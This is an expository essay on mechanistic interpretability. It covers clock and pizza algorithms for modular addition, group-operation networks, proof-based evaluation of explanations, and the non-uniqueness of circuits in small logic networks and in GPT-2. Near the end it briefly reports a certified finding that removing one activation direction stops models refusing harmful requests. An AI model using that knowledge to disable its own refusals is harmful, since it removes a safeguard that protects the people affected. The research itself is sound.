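Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add with modulus 113. They concluded that it places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. The twelve-hour dial is small enough to follow by hand. Each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 at 210. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

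$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=0.43-0.43=0,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta=0.75+0.25=1.$$

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The score is 1 for 3, about 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles with different step sizes, or frequencies. Consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 apart on the others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

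Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this. A sum of five cosines, one per circle, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the error on unseen sums. Deleting the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved performance. The identities also require multiplication. The researchers ran the network's MLP, a layer of 512 neurons, on every pair of numbers and found that its outputs matched the required cosines and sines, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. But they didn't explain how the layer helps to multiply.

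### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and argued that some networks use a different one. They compared two transformers trained with modulus 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply the representations of the two numbers. The other had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight, so its MLP receives only the average of their representations.

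On the dial, the average of the points for 8 and 7 is (−0.68, −0.68), at 225 degrees. The average for 1 and 2 is (0.68, 0.68), at 45 degrees. Both averages lie on the same line through the centre, as does the average of every other pair that adds up to 3. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, which is why the method is called "pizza". Doubling the angle of the average gives the angle of the answer, since twice 45 is 90, and twice 225 is 90 plus a full turn. The network can do this without multiplication because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, where *t* is the angle of the average. Absolute values are easy to compute because each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

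The pizza algorithm has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 7 and 1 is exactly the centre of the dial, and so is the average of 8 and 2, although the answers are 8 and 10. In general, if *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms score a candidate *c* for the sum *a* + *b* as follows:

$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{pizza: }\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

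Both algorithms give the right answer the highest score, unless the pizza's extra factor is zero. But only the pizza's scores depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence by dividing the spread of the right answers' scores among input pairs with the same difference by the spread over all pairs. They call this ratio distance irrelevance, and it is 0 if the difference completely determines the score.

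Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score responds to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings. The clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, and the two effects generally differ. The pizza uses only their sum, so the same small change has the same effect in either embedding.

| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
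|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | Well below 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy using one circle | Same for all differences | Zero for some differences | Same for all differences | Zero for some differences |

For the last row, the researchers deleted all but one of the circles from the embedding. The network with constant attention then got 32.8% of sums right, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

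Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention ranged from constant to ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the measurements changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and this change came later in wider networks. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used some circles one way and some the other. But these two algorithms don't cover everything the networks learned. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' criterion, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers.

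### What the middle layer computes

Nanda and colleagues had left open how the MLP could produce products out of ReLUs. Lawrence Chan, one of the co-authors, later proposed an answer based on the identity

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

For example, 3 × 5 = (3 + 5)²/4 − (3 − 5)²/4 = 16 − 1 = 15. A ReLU neuron's output is flat up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Adding the outputs of several neurons with different thresholds gives a bent line that can follow a parabola closely, so a network could approximate both squares and subtract one from the other.

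The current account comes from Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a study that Chan also worked on. They examined networks with constant attention and found that each neuron mostly responds to a single frequency. A neuron's input is a cosine wave in *a* + *b*, shifted by an angle φ called its phase, and its output weights form a cosine wave in *c* with a phase of their own. In the network they studied most closely, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases of the neurons for one frequency were spread around the whole circle, about 3 degrees apart on average. The sum over these neurons therefore approximates an integral:

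$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)\big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the clock's score, up to a constant. The formula omits the pizza's extra factor, which multiplies both sides. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. Its activation sets the rectangle's height, and the size of its weights sets the width. For the right answer to 0 + 0, the exact value is 0.67; twelve evenly spaced neurons would give 0.72, and twenty-four would give 0.68. In the real network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%.

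Yip and colleagues supported the integral with patterns in the weights but did not test it directly against the squares. Still, these patterns fit poorly with Chan's earlier idea. Building parabolas would take groups of neurons that respond to the same few combinations of inputs and switch on at different thresholds, whereas these neurons respond to combinations all the way around the circle. In addition, with constant attention, every neuron receives a weighted sum of the *averaged* embeddings, so none of them can receive *x* − *y*. This rules out the identity in its original form for constant attention, but not for the network with ordinary attention, for which Chan had proposed it.

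In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the output phases were close to twice the input phases for every main frequency.

Yip and colleagues also found a problem with identifying the algorithm from the outputs. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores of their supposed pizza network, while the pizza formula explained 86%. Because ReLU(*x*) = |*x*|/2 + *x*/2, part of each score comes from absolute values. When they kept only that part, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

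The neurons cause this by also responding weakly at twice their main frequency. That adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos\big(w(a-b)\big)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which helps the right answer most when *a* and *b* are opposite each other, exactly where the pizza fails. For 7 + 1 on the dial, *w*(*a* − *b*) is 180 degrees, so the first factor is −(−1) = 1. The network therefore does its main computation like a pizza and produces scores like a clock.

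### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the clock and the pizza as versions of one procedure, which resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

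A prime modulus like 59 doesn't split up this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that each neuron instead responds to an "approximate coset", a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for that neuron's frequency. The circles have different step sizes, so numbers that are close on one are usually far apart on another. Combining the circles therefore leaves one answer. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. They confirmed this growth for clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs.

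This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because McCracken and colleagues allow that clock and pizza circuits may be very different implementations of their abstract algorithm. They compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Two people could agree on every number in a network and still disagree about whether to count one algorithm or two.

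The same group later made a claim that does contradict the earlier work. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons before the ReLU. If attention has already done the clock's multiplication, all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. If it has only averaged the embeddings, the pairs should fill a disc. The researchers tested the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. In hundreds of newly trained networks, ordinary and constant attention again gave very similar results. The exception was an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, where the inputs to the neurons formed a torus in four dimensions, with a separate circle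 for each number.

They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. The evidence is strong against multiplication by attention alone but weaker against the original account, because Nanda and colleagues had said that attention and the MLP compute the products together. That is compatible with a disc halfway through.

The earlier measurements still need an explanation. Zhong and colleagues measured distance irrelevance at the output, and the network that Yip and colleagues studied shows that a dependence on *a* − *b* inside the network can largely disappear before the output. A high value therefore doesn't show that the hidden layer works like a clock. The asymmetric gradients are harder to explain. They may arise because ordinary attention computes its weights from the inputs, so a change to one embedding also changes the weights slightly,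 even if the result stays close to an average. If so, the two networks differ in a real but minor way.

In at least one other case, an algorithm seemed different only because of the coordinates researchers had used. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seem to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a Fourier transform suited to addition. With modulus 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3: 3² leaves remainder 2, 3³ leaves 6, and 3⁵ leaves 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, or 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent before applying the transform, they found that the network used only a few frequencies, as with addition, and that its algorithm reduced to addition.

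### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The six ways to rearrange three objects form another group. Researchers have trained networks to take two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and predict the single rearrangement equivalent to doing *y* and then *x*.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. If the three objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or a reflection, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. This assignment of matrices is called a representation. Multiplying the matrices for *x* and *y* gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. To score a candidate *z*, the network multiplies that matrix by the one that undoes *z* and adds up the diagonal entries. If *z* is right, the product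 leaves every corner in place and the total is 2. Otherwise the product is a rotation, with a total of −1, or a reflection, with a total of 0. For modular addition the matrices are all rotations, and a rotation by θ has a total of 2 cos θ, so the scores are twice the clock's.

Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and concluded that the networks work with cosets instead. One example of a coset is the two rearrangements that move an object from place 1 to place 2. Whether the combined rearrangement does this depends only on where *y* sends the object in place 1 and from which place *x* sends an object to place 2. Suppose a neuron represents each of these places by its number and subtracts the second from the first. If *y* sends the object to place 3 and *x* moves an object from place 3 to place 2, the result is 3 − 3 = 0, and the neuron stays inactive. If *x* instead moves an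 object from place 1 to place 2, the result is 3 − 1 = 2, so the neuron becomes active and its output weights lower the scores of both rearrangements in the coset. A second neuron does the same for negative differences. After many such eliminations, only the right answer still has a high score.

These seemingly incompatible accounts rest on properties that a neuron can have at the same time. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on the 120 rearrangements of five objects. In all of them, the neurons' weights were both combinations of the entries of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. The dispute is therefore about how the neurons work together. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions,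 but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the results also favored that algorithm.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that explains both properties. The triangle's matrices only swap its corners around. In this account, each neuron's weight for a rearrangement depends on where one corner ends up, measured along a fixed direction. The weight therefore comes from the matrix and is the same for all rearrangements that send that corner to the same place. A complete circuit has one neuron for every pair of corners. For the triangle, their formula gives every candidate answer the same starting score and subtracts a penalty for misplaced corners, which is zero only for the right answer.

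For five objects, the simplest version has five "corners" in four dimensions and needs 25 neurons. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten corners, and therefore at least 100 neurons. This difference explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the first much more often than the second. Their account gave no reason to expect a difference between two representations of the same dimension.

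### An interpretation as a shortcut in a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for the trained networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had introduced this method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes a lot of computation. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, but that bound is useless, or vacuous. A correct interpretation should make it possible to prove a good bound with less computation than running the network on every input.

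The program of Wu and colleagues takes the real weights and an interpretation, and does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly.
2. It finds a lower limit on how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network.
3. It finds an upper limit on how much the scores of the real and idealised networks can differ.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

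The program's guarantee holds even if the interpretation is wrong, but the guaranteed accuracy will then probably be low, because the idealised network is likely to be far from the real one. If the interpretation is only vague, the program has to use the worst case for whatever it leaves open, or check those cases one by one. A person can therefore give a convincing explanation of a network without being able to prove anything from it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states that a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and that a proof that needs less computation indicates a simpler one.

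In the networks for five objects, symmetry lets the corner account save most of the work. The idealised network has the same lead for all 14,400 input pairs, so the program needs to run it only once.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Corners | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the corners combines very different results: the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks actually didn't fit the account. In some, the fixed direction varied from neuron to neuron, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. Among the 55 networks without either fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The threefold saving in time is modest, but it should grow for larger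 groups, because the time needed to run every input rises with the cube of the group's size, while the time needed for the proof rises with its square.

The coset account gave a guarantee of zero for every network. It specifies that a neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement is in the coset, but not how large their sum is otherwise, so the program had to allow for sums close to zero. Wu and colleagues accept that this doesn't refute the account, since someone might find a cleverer way to turn it into a proof. The table has no row for the matrix multiplication account. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step as a black box, and Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. So the proofs didn't settle which of the two original accounts was right, but they supported a third account that is more detailed than either.

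A tight proof that takes little compute to check is strong evidence that the idealised network is close to the real one. It doesn't show that the interpretation is identifiable, because a different description of the same weights might support an equally good proof. The test works best when one account specifies details that the other leaves open, as happened here.

### Why the proofs stay small

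The main obstacle to using this method on larger networks is that proofs have to allow for the worst case. Every part of a real network deviates slightly from its idealised version. These deviations usually look like noise and largely cancel out, but proving that they do requires checking them, which makes the proof longer. Yip and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. The actual error of their integral approximation was 3% to 5%, but the best limit they could prove without much computation was between 48% and 70%, and it covered only the MLP's output, not the accuracy of the whole network. The problem compounds across layers. If each of ten layers can at most double an error, the proof has to allow for an initial error of 0.01 growing to about 10. Gross and colleagues also name the accumulation of such patternless errors as a key obstacle.

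Researchers have also had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of latents to rebuild the activations of many layers. The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple children's stories. They proved useful bounds for individual MLP layers, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous.

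Two other methods from 2026 aim for more limited guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits that provably match the network over a range of inputs, but this software still can't handle state-of-the-art models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, hold for all small changes to a given input. Either method could refute an interpretation that holds only at the exact inputs tested, but two rival algorithms that behave the same throughout the range would both pass.

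The crosscoder study also found that two dictionaries can be almost equally good at rebuilding the activations while one gives a much simpler account of what the neurons do with them. One source of error in the study's proofs is that several latents affect the same neuron and the ReLU mixes their contributions, so the researchers penalized this during training. In one layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Even penalties stronger than this one increased the reconstruction error by only about 20%.

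## Logic networks that many explanations fit equally well

In the arithmetic networks, researchers compared only the two or three explanations that had been proposed. A network that computes a single logic function is small enough that researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many fit. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that the field's own standards don't lead to a unique explanation for networks of this kind.

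An explanation has to specify where in the network a computation happens and what the computation is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways to find one. Bottom-up researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, then work out what the circuit's components do. Top-down researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that match its variables. They usually test the match with activation patching, which should change the network's answer in the way the algorithm predicts. Citing Méloux and colleagues, Sun and Toneva say that neither approach identifies a single explanation, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

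### Two circuits in one network

A network built by hand shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and has four hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,a+b-1),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,a-b),\quad h_4=\max(0,\,b-a).$$

Its score is $h_1-2h_2+h_3+h_4$, and it answers yes if the score is above ½.

| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Full score | Score from h₁ and h₂ alone | Score from h₃ and h₄ alone |
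|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can find the circuits by keeping each possible set of neurons, deleting the rest and checking the output for all four input combinations. Of the 16 sets, six still compute XOR. The two smallest contain two neurons each and have none in common. The counting pair, $h_1$ and $h_2$, adds up the inputs and cancels the result when both are true. The difference pair, $h_3$ and $h_4$, checks for $a$ without $b$ and for $b$ without $a$. These accounts of how the network computes XOR are incompatible, because only the counting account has a variable for "both inputs are true". We can't choose between them by circuit size, because each pair has four incoming and two outgoing connections.

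Researchers call a circuit observationally faithful on a set of inputs if it gives the same outputs as the full network on those inputs. Both pairs are perfectly faithful on the four inputs. Adding a little noise doesn't distinguish them either, because both pairs and the full network still give the right answer as long as each input moves by less than 0.25.

Inputs further away separate the pairs but don't consistently favor either one. At (½, ½), the counting pair scores 1 and the difference pair scores 0. The full network scores 1 and outputs yes, matching the counting pair. At (0, 2), the counting pair scores 0 and the difference pair scores 2. The full network again outputs yes, this time matching the difference pair. XOR doesn't define the correct output at either point, so a researcher who tested only one of them would have got a clear result that depended on which one they chose.

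### Changing neurons instead of inputs

Interventions give a similar split. In the table, each account predicts that changing a neuron outside its own pair has no effect.

| Input and intervention | Counting pair predicts | Difference pair predicts | Network answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), set h₂ to 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| (1, 1), set h₃ to 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 0), set h₁ to 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
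| (1, 0), set h₃ to 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

Each account is correct in two of the four cases. A third account, on which the network outputs yes whenever either pair does, is correct in all four. But it fails if we set $h_2$ to 1 on the input (1, 0), because the score drops to 0 and the network outputs no, although the difference pair alone still outputs yes. Only the full formula for the score gets every intervention right, and that formula only restates the network.

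So the two pairs conflicted only because each was presented as the network's only circuit. Either pair is enough to produce correct answers, and the network still answers correctly if it loses either one. It contains both a circuit that counts and a circuit that compares.

### Labelling the neurons

A researcher who has settled on the counting pair still has to say what its neurons represent. On the four inputs, $h_1$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and $h_2$ takes the values 0 and 1. If each neuron represents a statement that is true or false, there are eight ways to label the values of $h_1$ "true" or "false" and four ways to label those of $h_2$, which makes 32 interpretations of the pair. We can rule out any interpretation that gives the same labels to two inputs with different answers, because no rule for combining the labels could get both answers right.

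Twelve interpretations remain. In four of them, $h_1$ stands for "at least one input is true" or its negation, and $h_2$ stands for "both are true" or its negation. The other eight give $h_1$ one label when its value is 1 and the other label when its value is 0 or 2, so $h_1$ stands for "exactly one input is true" or its negation. Under these eight interpretations, $h_1$ already computes XOR, so $h_2$ can mean anything.

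No input can refute the strange reading, because $h_2$ is always 1 when $h_1$ is 2. More generally, $h_2$ equals $h_1-1$ whenever $h_1$ is at least 1. An intervention can break this link. If we copy $h_1=2$ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), where $h_2$ is 0, the score is 2 and the answer is yes. When $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, the score is 0 and the answer is no. The strange reading gives these two states the same labels, so none of its eight versions can predict both answers.

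The remaining four interpretations pass every such swap. They differ only in whether we say that $h_2$ detects "both" or the absence of "not both", and likewise for $h_1$, so no observation could distinguish them. Interventions therefore rule out eight of the twelve interpretations that recordings of the neurons allowed, and the other four are the same interpretation worded differently.

The example also shows why top-down research needs to limit where it looks for a variable. The combination $h_1-2h_2$ tracks "exactly one input is true", although $h_1$ alone doesn't, and changing that combination changes the answer as it should. This is harmless in a two-neuron circuit, where the combination is the score. In a large network, someone who can combine activations in any way can find almost any variable. Sun and Toneva cite a result of Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild assumptions,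 even an interpretation that specifies the steps of a computation can fit every circuit if researchers allow all possible mappings from activations to variables.

### Wider networks and additional tasks

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at ICLR 2026, examines when several equivalent circuits appear in small networks trained on logic functions. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, were only weakly related to uniqueness. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks reduced to one causal pathway, with increasingly redundant circuits.

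A network with one pathway can still have many circuits, because the raw count rises easily. Adding a fifth neuron with no effect on the score to the hand-built network doubles the number of working circuits from 6 to 12, because every old circuit works with or without it. Adding a second copy of $h_3$ raises the number to 14. Neither change introduces a new way of computing XOR. A large count may therefore reflect redundant or unused neurons, and the number of working circuits that contain no smaller working circuit would be more informative.

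Adding a second task can make one explanation look like the only one when it isn't. Suppose the hand-built network must also report whether both inputs are true, and does so by reading $h_2$. A circuit that does both tasks must include $h_2$, which the difference pair lacks, so the counting pair is now the only smallest circuit. But the network still computes XOR exactly as before, and the difference pair contributes just as much to the score.

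### Language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports the same surplus of explanations in large language models. It searched for circuits that perform well on common benchmark tasks but share as little structure as possible, and found them with all the major search methods. It also found a structure with only three edges (connections between components) in which no single edge is indispensable. In the hand-built network, too, we can remove $h_1$, $h_3$ or $h_4$ without changing any of the four answers, though we can't remove all three.

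They explain this with a counting argument. If each edge adds its own amount to the model's score for an answer, a circuit's score is the sum over its edges. Twenty edges form 1,048,576 subsets. If every sum lies between −10 and 10, rounding to two decimal places leaves only 2,001 possible scores, so at least 525 subsets must share the same score. The small differences hidden by rounding don't change the model's answer as long as the right answer is far enough ahead. By the same argument, about 2,200 edges are enough to guarantee that two subsets match on 200 prompts at once, and that is not many edges for a language model.

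This simple version shows only that some subsets match each other, and two circuits could match because both are wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves a stronger result, that some circuits with little overlap are also faithful to the task. But the theorem assumes that contributions approximately add up, at least locally. I expect this assumption to be least accurate for a circuit of three edges, since nearly the whole model has been removed.

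Evidence from GPT-2 points the other way, at least on a narrower question. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that carry the answer when the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In each test, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last word with outputs from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, and counted a success if the model then preferred "John". They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences.

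The smallest set of heads with a success rate above 90% had three heads in the original GPT-2 small and two in each of five models that differ only in their random seed. In every model, only one set of that size passed. For the five seed models, the researchers checked all 10,296 pairs of heads, so the result doesn't depend on their choice of 14 heads. This is compatible with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which allows larger circuits and builds them from edges, which far outnumber heads. Whether the set is unique does depend on the threshold and on asking for the smallest set. In GPT-2 small, the three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, and a threshold of 95% would have required a fourth.

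### When two interpretations count as the same

Sun and Toneva approach the surplus of explanations differently, by asking when two interpretations are equivalent. They call the networks that an interpretation correctly describes its implementations. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of either is within a small distance of some implementation of the other.

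By this definition, the four surviving labellings of the counting pair are equivalent, because any network that fits one fits all of them. The counting pair detects whether at least one input is true and whether both are. It also computes whether exactly one input is true. These two descriptions are not equivalent, because the difference pair on its own implements the second, looser description but not the first.

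This is why Sun and Toneva say that an interpretation, unlike an algorithm in the everyday sense, belongs to a chosen level of abstraction. They argue that defining equivalence without fixing a level gives pathological results, which the extreme cases make plausible. If the description has a single step, "compute the output from the input", every network with the right behaviour implements it, so all of them run the same algorithm. If the description is the whole circuit, with every weight, nothing else implements it, so no two networks run the same algorithm. Useful comparisons require someone to choose a level between these extremes. For example, the clock and pizza networks for modular addition ran the same algorithm when described in terms of approximate cosets but, by the original account, different algorithms when described in terms of multiplying or averaging.

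The test for equivalence compares two networks without anyone having to interpret them first. It makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. If both networks implement the same interpretation, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

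They first tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

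Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models for completing sentences with "Mary" or "John". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This result is less convincing than the one for the hand-written algorithms because the families also differ in their training data and other details, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two pairs from different families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a possible reason.

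The surplus of circuits also complicates the method, because making the variants requires knowing which components don't matter. Sun and Toneva say it is enough to identify individual components whose removal leaves the behaviour unchanged, which is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. In the hand-built network, $h_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ each pass this test, but changing all three at once would destroy the computation. Changing only some of them requires deciding which pair to treat as the real circuit.

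### What it costs to certify a claim

A researcher studying a large model can't list every input or every intervention, so even a well-defined claim rests on a sample. He et al. work out how large the sample has to be for claims of the form "this quantity is above this threshold", using procedures that assert a false claim with a probability of at most α, such as 5%. For a given mechanism, they find the mechanism that is hardest to tell apart from it among all those that would make the claim false. The information distance, $D^*$, is the average evidence each trial provides against this closest alternative if the researcher chooses the trials as well as possible.

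Their main theorem has two parts. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. A valid procedure will assert it at most a fraction α of the time, as it might if the claim were false. If $D^*$ is above zero, certification is possible, and any procedure that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. There is a procedure that gets close to this minimum as α becomes very small, even if the researcher starts out knowing nothing about the mechanism.

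The GPT-2 models give an example. In one of them, the best pair of heads succeeds 97.5% of the time. The claim is that some pair succeeds more than 90% of the time, so the closest alternative is a model in which this pair succeeds exactly 90% of the time. Each trial then provides

$$0.975\,\log\frac{0.975}{0.9}+0.025\,\log\frac{0.025}{0.1}\approx 0.043$$

units of evidence on average. With α = 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so the minimum is about 69 trials. The procedure of He and colleagues typically took 391. In another model the best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time. The claim is the same, and just as true, but the minimum is roughly 20,000 trials and the procedure took 72,728. The cost grows approximately with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold.

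Many published claims about circuits rest on a success rate measured on a fixed batch of prompts. He et al. found that this is risky when the success rate is close to the threshold. When the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, testing on 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time, and testing on 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time.

$D^*$ can be exactly zero when only behaviour is measured. The paper's clearest example involves integrated information (φ), a measure used in one theory of consciousness. φ is roughly how much of a system's influence on its own past and next states would disappear if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. He and colleagues describe a network of four units with feedback, for which φ is 0.28 bits, and a chain without feedback, for which it is 0. Two steps after any input, both give the same outputs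 with the same probabilities, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot establish that φ is above zero. He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that matches it in this way. Recording one internal unit distinguishes the two networks, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Partial access to a network's internals may not be enough to determine its φ. If researchers record only one step per trial and leave out one of the four units, networks whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical data, no matter how many trials the researchers run. Recording more units, recording later steps or intervening on the unrecorded unit can supply the missing information.

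The evidence that a network's behaviour doesn't determine its circuit comes from examples, not from a proof that different circuits can produce exactly the same outputs. Of 30 small recurrent networks that all performed their task perfectly, ten needed two hidden units to carry the relevant variable, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Among language models that recall capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, one with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads, while related models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each needed three. Equal accuracy doesn't mean identical probabilities for every word, so comparing outputs closely might have distinguished these models, but it wouldn't have shown how many heads they use.

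Altogether, He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, after predicting the resources each test would need. They certified 220 of the claims, and the resources used fell within the predicted range for 89% of these.

Most of these claims are that *some* set of heads, up to a given size, is sufficient, so certifying one doesn't show which rival explanation is correct. In the hand-built network, "some pair of neurons computes XOR" is easy to certify, and either pair is evidence for it. The same applies to their result on refusal. They certified for five models that removing some direction from the activations stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. They conclude that refusals depend on one direction, but they certified only that removing one direction is enough, and removing a different one might be enough too.

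### Whether it matters that explanations aren't unique

One reply is that a unique explanation is unnecessary. An engineer needs an explanation that predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it, and if several explanations do both, any of them is good enough.

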